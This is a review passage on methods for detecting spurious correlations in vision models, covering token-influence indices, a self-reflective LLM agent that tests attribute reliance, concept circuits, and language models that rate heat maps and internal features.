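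$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean influence outside the box}}{\text{mean influence inside the box}} \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{maximum influence outside the box}}{\text{maximum influence inside the box}}$$

Kang and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. Suppose a box contains 50 tokens, each with an influence of 0.01, and a source tag is a single token with an influence of 0.2. All other tokens have zero influence unless the table gives another value.

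| Case | M-TSI | A-TSI |
|---|---|---|
| The tag is outside the box | 20 | 0.14 |
| The tag replaces one of the tokens inside the box | 0 | 0 |
| No tag, but a valid cue gives every token outside the box an influence of 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The average index misses the tag because it spreads the influence over 146 outside tokens. Kang and colleagues also prefer the maximum index.

They applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. They compared three networks with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels. The other two were first trained without labels, one with DINO, which passes features from one network to another, and the other with MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images.

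| Training | M-TSI, all three networks correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all three networks correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on features outside the box when they misclassify an image. The maximum index supports this on average, but the average index supports the opposite for two of the three networks.

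Sorting images by M-TSI revealed watermarks that influenced the predictions. The researchers also applied the method to mammograms, using the breast area instead of a box. In some high-scoring images, the networks relied on chest fat outside the breast.

### When the box is the wrong standard

The box replaces a person's judgment, on the assumption that everything inside it is valid and everything outside it is spurious. Among correctly classified images, the network trained on labels had its highest average M-TSI for "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35). These objects are tiny, and a person would also look at the keyboard to recognise a space bar. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as spurious.

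Kang and colleagues manually examined several hundred high-scoring images. Besides small objects and inconsistent boxes, they found related objects, such as players in sports photographs, and classes that look almost the same. The index selected the images, but people still had to work out which ones showed a fault.

The opposite error occurs when an artifact lies on the object. A watermark across a carton is inside the box, and so is the size of an ovarian follicle, so relying on either would lower the index.

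Removing one token at a time can also miss a cue that appears in several places, such as the signs of the hospital system that Zech and colleagues found across chest X-rays. Removing a single region might change nothing, because other regions contain the same information.

Most datasets don't have boxes, so Kang and colleagues tried attention maps. Attention weights describe how much each token contributes when a transformer combines information. The researchers treated the tokens with the most attention as the object, trying from 5 to 80 tokens, and compared the results with those from real boxes. Even with the best number of tokens, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.57 for M-TSI, although it was 0.67 to 0.84 for A-TSI.

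A high correlation would not make attention a safe substitute. If a network's attention is highest on a source tag, the tag becomes part of the "object" and reliance on it no longer counts as spurious. Kang and colleagues advise against using attention maps as a direct replacement.

They had no true labels of spurious reliance to test the index against. As a partial check, they used 4,375 images from 20 classes for which people had helped identify the valid regions. They added noise inside or outside those regions and measured which caused the larger drop in confidence. For 60% to 80% of the images, depending on the network and index, the noise test and the index agreed on whether features outside the valid regions mattered more. That agreement is too low to accept the index's result for a single image without checking it.

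### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

An agent is a language model that can run programs and use their results to decide what to do next. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its input is a class name and access to a vision model's scores, and its output is a description of an attribute the model relies on. It works in rounds:

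1. The agent retrieves real images with high scores and proposes attributes that could explain them.
2. It generates or edits images to vary an attribute, such as the colour of a suit, and measures how the score changes.
3. When the results seem consistent, it writes a conclusion.
4. A separate instance of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that contain the object and the attribute, and ten of images that contain the object without it. An image generator produces the pictures, and the vision model scores them.
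5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. On the new images, scores were highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four.

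The agent was tested on 130 models built to rely on known attributes. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute and lowers the score if it is missing. The 18 attributes cover colours, materials, settings, the state of the object, and the gender or age of a person using it.

The researchers measured how often a description correctly predicted whether a new image would get a high or low score. This accuracy rose over successive rounds and exceeded the best result from ten independent agents that didn't revise their conclusions, so the gain didn't come only from making more attempts.

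When a language model compared the descriptions with the true ones, it preferred the reflective agent's over those of three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons for strongly biased models. An even split would be 50%, so this is a moderate gain. The difference was larger for ten extra models that each relied on two attributes:

| Models for which the agent found both attributes | Both attributes needed for a high score | Either attribute sufficient |
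|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Without reflection | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last column matters most for an audit. A classifier that accepts either a horse shape or a source tag is of this kind. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops searching after it finds one attribute.

The benchmark is also easier than a real search in that all 18 attributes are easy to name and to request from an image generator. None resembles a source tag, blur or padding. A generator may not be able to reproduce a marker specific to one hospital, so the agent might never test it.

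Li and colleagues also ran the agent on two widely used models, CLIP (which matches images with text) and YOLOv8 (which detects objects). They then checked five of its findings on real photographs. The table shows how much higher the average score was with the attribute than without it.

| Model and concept | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
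| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The effect had the same direction in all five cases. It was large for pedestrians, where the attribute was a crosswalk, but very small for wine glasses in real images.

### What the agent leaves to people

The agent checks whether its description of a model's reliance is accurate, not whether that reliance is a fault. An accurate description would pass whether a bus detector relied on wheels or on a city street. Li and colleagues say the agent is meant to reveal reliance and people should judge it. Relying on crosswalks might help a detector in a city centre, but it could be dangerous when someone crosses the road elsewhere.

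A language model's expectations still influence the search. The agent's instructions are to look for "biases", with suggested categories such as setting, demographics and lighting. The agent did worse on models that reversed a stereotype, such as an apron detector that preferred men. Li and colleagues think the language model's assumptions probably explain this. The same weakness could affect a search for artifacts, which are often things nobody would expect to matter.

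The price is comparable to crowd review's. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. If three rounds are enough and cost scales with the number of rounds, 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost about $900 and take 500 to 1,000 hours on one graphics card. Crowd review of five features per class would cost about $2,500, but that price also includes judging each feature.

### Concept circuits and rare features

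Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for confounders in a vision transformer's internal connections instead of testing it on edited images. They also replace the human judgment with a statistic, in the following steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the transformer's computation with features that are mostly inactive. Each feature should correspond to something recognisable, such as graffiti.
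2. Find the feature $t$ that most affects the score of the class.
3. Measure how strongly every earlier feature $s$ is linked to $t$.
4. Count how often $s$ and $t$ are active together in photographs of the class, taken from three different collections.
5. Flag $s$ as spurious if the link is strong but the two features rarely occur together.

The basic strength of a link is

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} d_s^{(l)},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

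Here $d_s^{(l)}$ is what feature $s$ adds to the computation at layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the pattern that activates feature $t$. The weight is large when the output of $s$ resembles that pattern.

For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti and bird feeders as possible confounders for "freight car" and "hummingbird", respectively. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found and confirmed both. The agreement is encouraging, but two known examples don't show how many flagged features are false alarms or how many confounders the method misses.

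The basic weight can also be large for features that have little to do with each other. To reduce this interference, Chen and colleagues multiply it by the share of images in which both features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ active}) \times w_{s\to t}$$

They tested the correction by replacing the ten features most strongly linked to a class by their average values. For the transformer trained with ImageNet labels, accuracy fell from 70% to 44% with the corrected weights and to 60% with the basic ones. Replacing random features reduced it to 66%.

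The correction makes rare artifacts harder to find, as averaging heat maps does. But without the correction, a strong link between features that rarely occur together may just be interference.

A more basic problem is that rarity and validity are different things:

| | Rarely occurs with the class | Often occurs with the class |
|---|---|---|
| Valid feature | An unusual sign of a disease: wrongly flagged | The shape of a horse: correctly accepted |
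| Confounder | Graffiti on freight cars: correctly flagged | Water around boats: wrongly accepted |

Chen and colleagues call features with strong links and frequent co-occurrence "causal". Combining several collections helps if an artifact is common in only one of them, as a source tag might be, but not with water, which surrounds boats in photographs from almost any source.

### The claim to be first

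In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to find a spurious correlation that nobody had suspected, involving the padding around aeroplanes. This contradicts a later statement by Chen and colleagues that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first work that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also credits the clustering of attribution maps with revealing Clever Hans predictors without predefined concepts. The agent built by Li and colleagues doesn't need a list of suspected attributes either.

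Concept circuits automate only part of the judgment. In SpRAy and the review by Neuhaus and colleagues, a person decided which clusters or components were suspicious. Concept circuits use a fixed rule instead, but someone still has to look at the images that activate a feature to learn that it represents graffiti. Chen and colleagues list this among their method's limitations.

### Multimodal models as heat-map readers

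Developers can give a heat map to a language model that processes images and ask whether the map makes sense. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, compared language models' ratings of heat maps with their own. They computed Grad-CAM maps for 200 images and rated each from 0 (random) to 5 (perfect). The language models rated two versions of the maps, one drawn over the photograph as usual and one that blacked out everything except the relevant areas.

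| Correlation with human ratings | Blacked-out version | Ordinary heat map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The average correlation between the human raters was 0.71, higher than the models' correlation with the raters. The colours of an ordinary heat map can hide details of the object, which may explain why Gemini did better with the blacked-out version.

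In another test, the researchers trained 31 classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, some of them on data with a red dot on every cat picture. For each classifier, they measured the share of 20 training images that the classifier got wrong or the language model rated low. The correlation between this share and the presence of the dot in training had a magnitude of 0.70. This suggests that automated ratings can help identify faulty classifiers, at least when the artifact is an obvious dot away from the animal.

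Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, asked for a more specific judgment. They divided each heat map into clusters of relevance and gave GPT-4o the clusters, the original image, its label and an expert's short description of the class. GPT-4o assessed each cluster, and they used a second request to turn the assessment into a yes-or-no verdict.

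In one of their datasets, hospital tags appeared on half of the X-rays of healthy knees but only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. The table shows how often a cluster flagged by the language model contained part of a tag. It also shows how much using the verdicts to correct the classifier improved the worst group's accuracy.

| Language model | Correct flags | Improvement in worst-group accuracy |
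|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The choice of model matters, and Nguyen and colleagues' results for older models probably understate what newer ones can do. However, the first column doesn't count tags the language model failed to flag.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a data science background and some familiarity with medical imaging to pick out irrelevant clusters. The participants agreed with GPT-4o's choices in 88% of cases. This is better evidence of agreement about which clusters are irrelevant than a general rating of a heat map would be, but Koebler and colleagues did not describe the participants as radiologists or dermatologists.

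GPT-4o could recognise that a tag was irrelevant, but it couldn't decide which part of a knee mattered. For skin images, it rejected every cluster outside the lesion, with or without a coloured bandage. Drawing a bounding box around the lesion would apply the same rule, which accepts any confounder on the lesion itself. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that location can't always separate valid features from spurious ones.

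Their method of choosing images could also help human reviewers. They selected the training images on which the classifier was most certain, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions. This raised the share of knee images with a tag from 25% to 56%, so a reviewer would need 4 images instead of 11 for a 95% chance of seeing a tag.

### Language models as judges of features

A language model can also judge features, as the crowd workers did for ImageNet. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes 4,096 internal directions of CLIP in words, has GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each description relates to "background" or "location", and removes every direction rated 3 or more out of 5. The paper calls manual inspection intractable, but at 45 seconds per direction it would take one person about 51 hours, which is tedious but possible for a single model. GPT-5-mini also rated the directions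 only against concepts that a person had already chosen, since the researchers knew that background was the confounder in their bird dataset.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), people list valid and spurious concepts for a class, and the computer measures how closely each neuron matches them. For the class "ox", this showed that one network used features related to carts, palm trees and a copyright watermark. The method could still miss an artifact that isn't on either list.

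In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model more freedom. Their classifier was trained to detect a collapsed lung, and every training image with the condition also showed a chest drain, the confounder that Zech and colleagues had warned about. Fel and Kowal's team selected the 120 internal features that best separated the two classes and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score each from 0 to 10.

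One version of the request asked whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. The other asked only whether a feature marked a cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features scored that high. Besides drains, the cues included electrode leads, printed text and the black border of the image. Claude didn't have labels showing which images contained a drain.

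Without correction, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Correction based on either set of features could match or exceed the balanced result. With only 25 test patients in each group, small differences mean little, but the improvement over 33.3% is substantial.

Of these studies, this one automates the search and the judgment most completely. A person still had to define the condition and tell Claude that evidence of treatment doesn't count as evidence of disease. The search also covered only the 120 features that best separated the classes, so Claude could not judge artifacts that affected too few images to rank among them.
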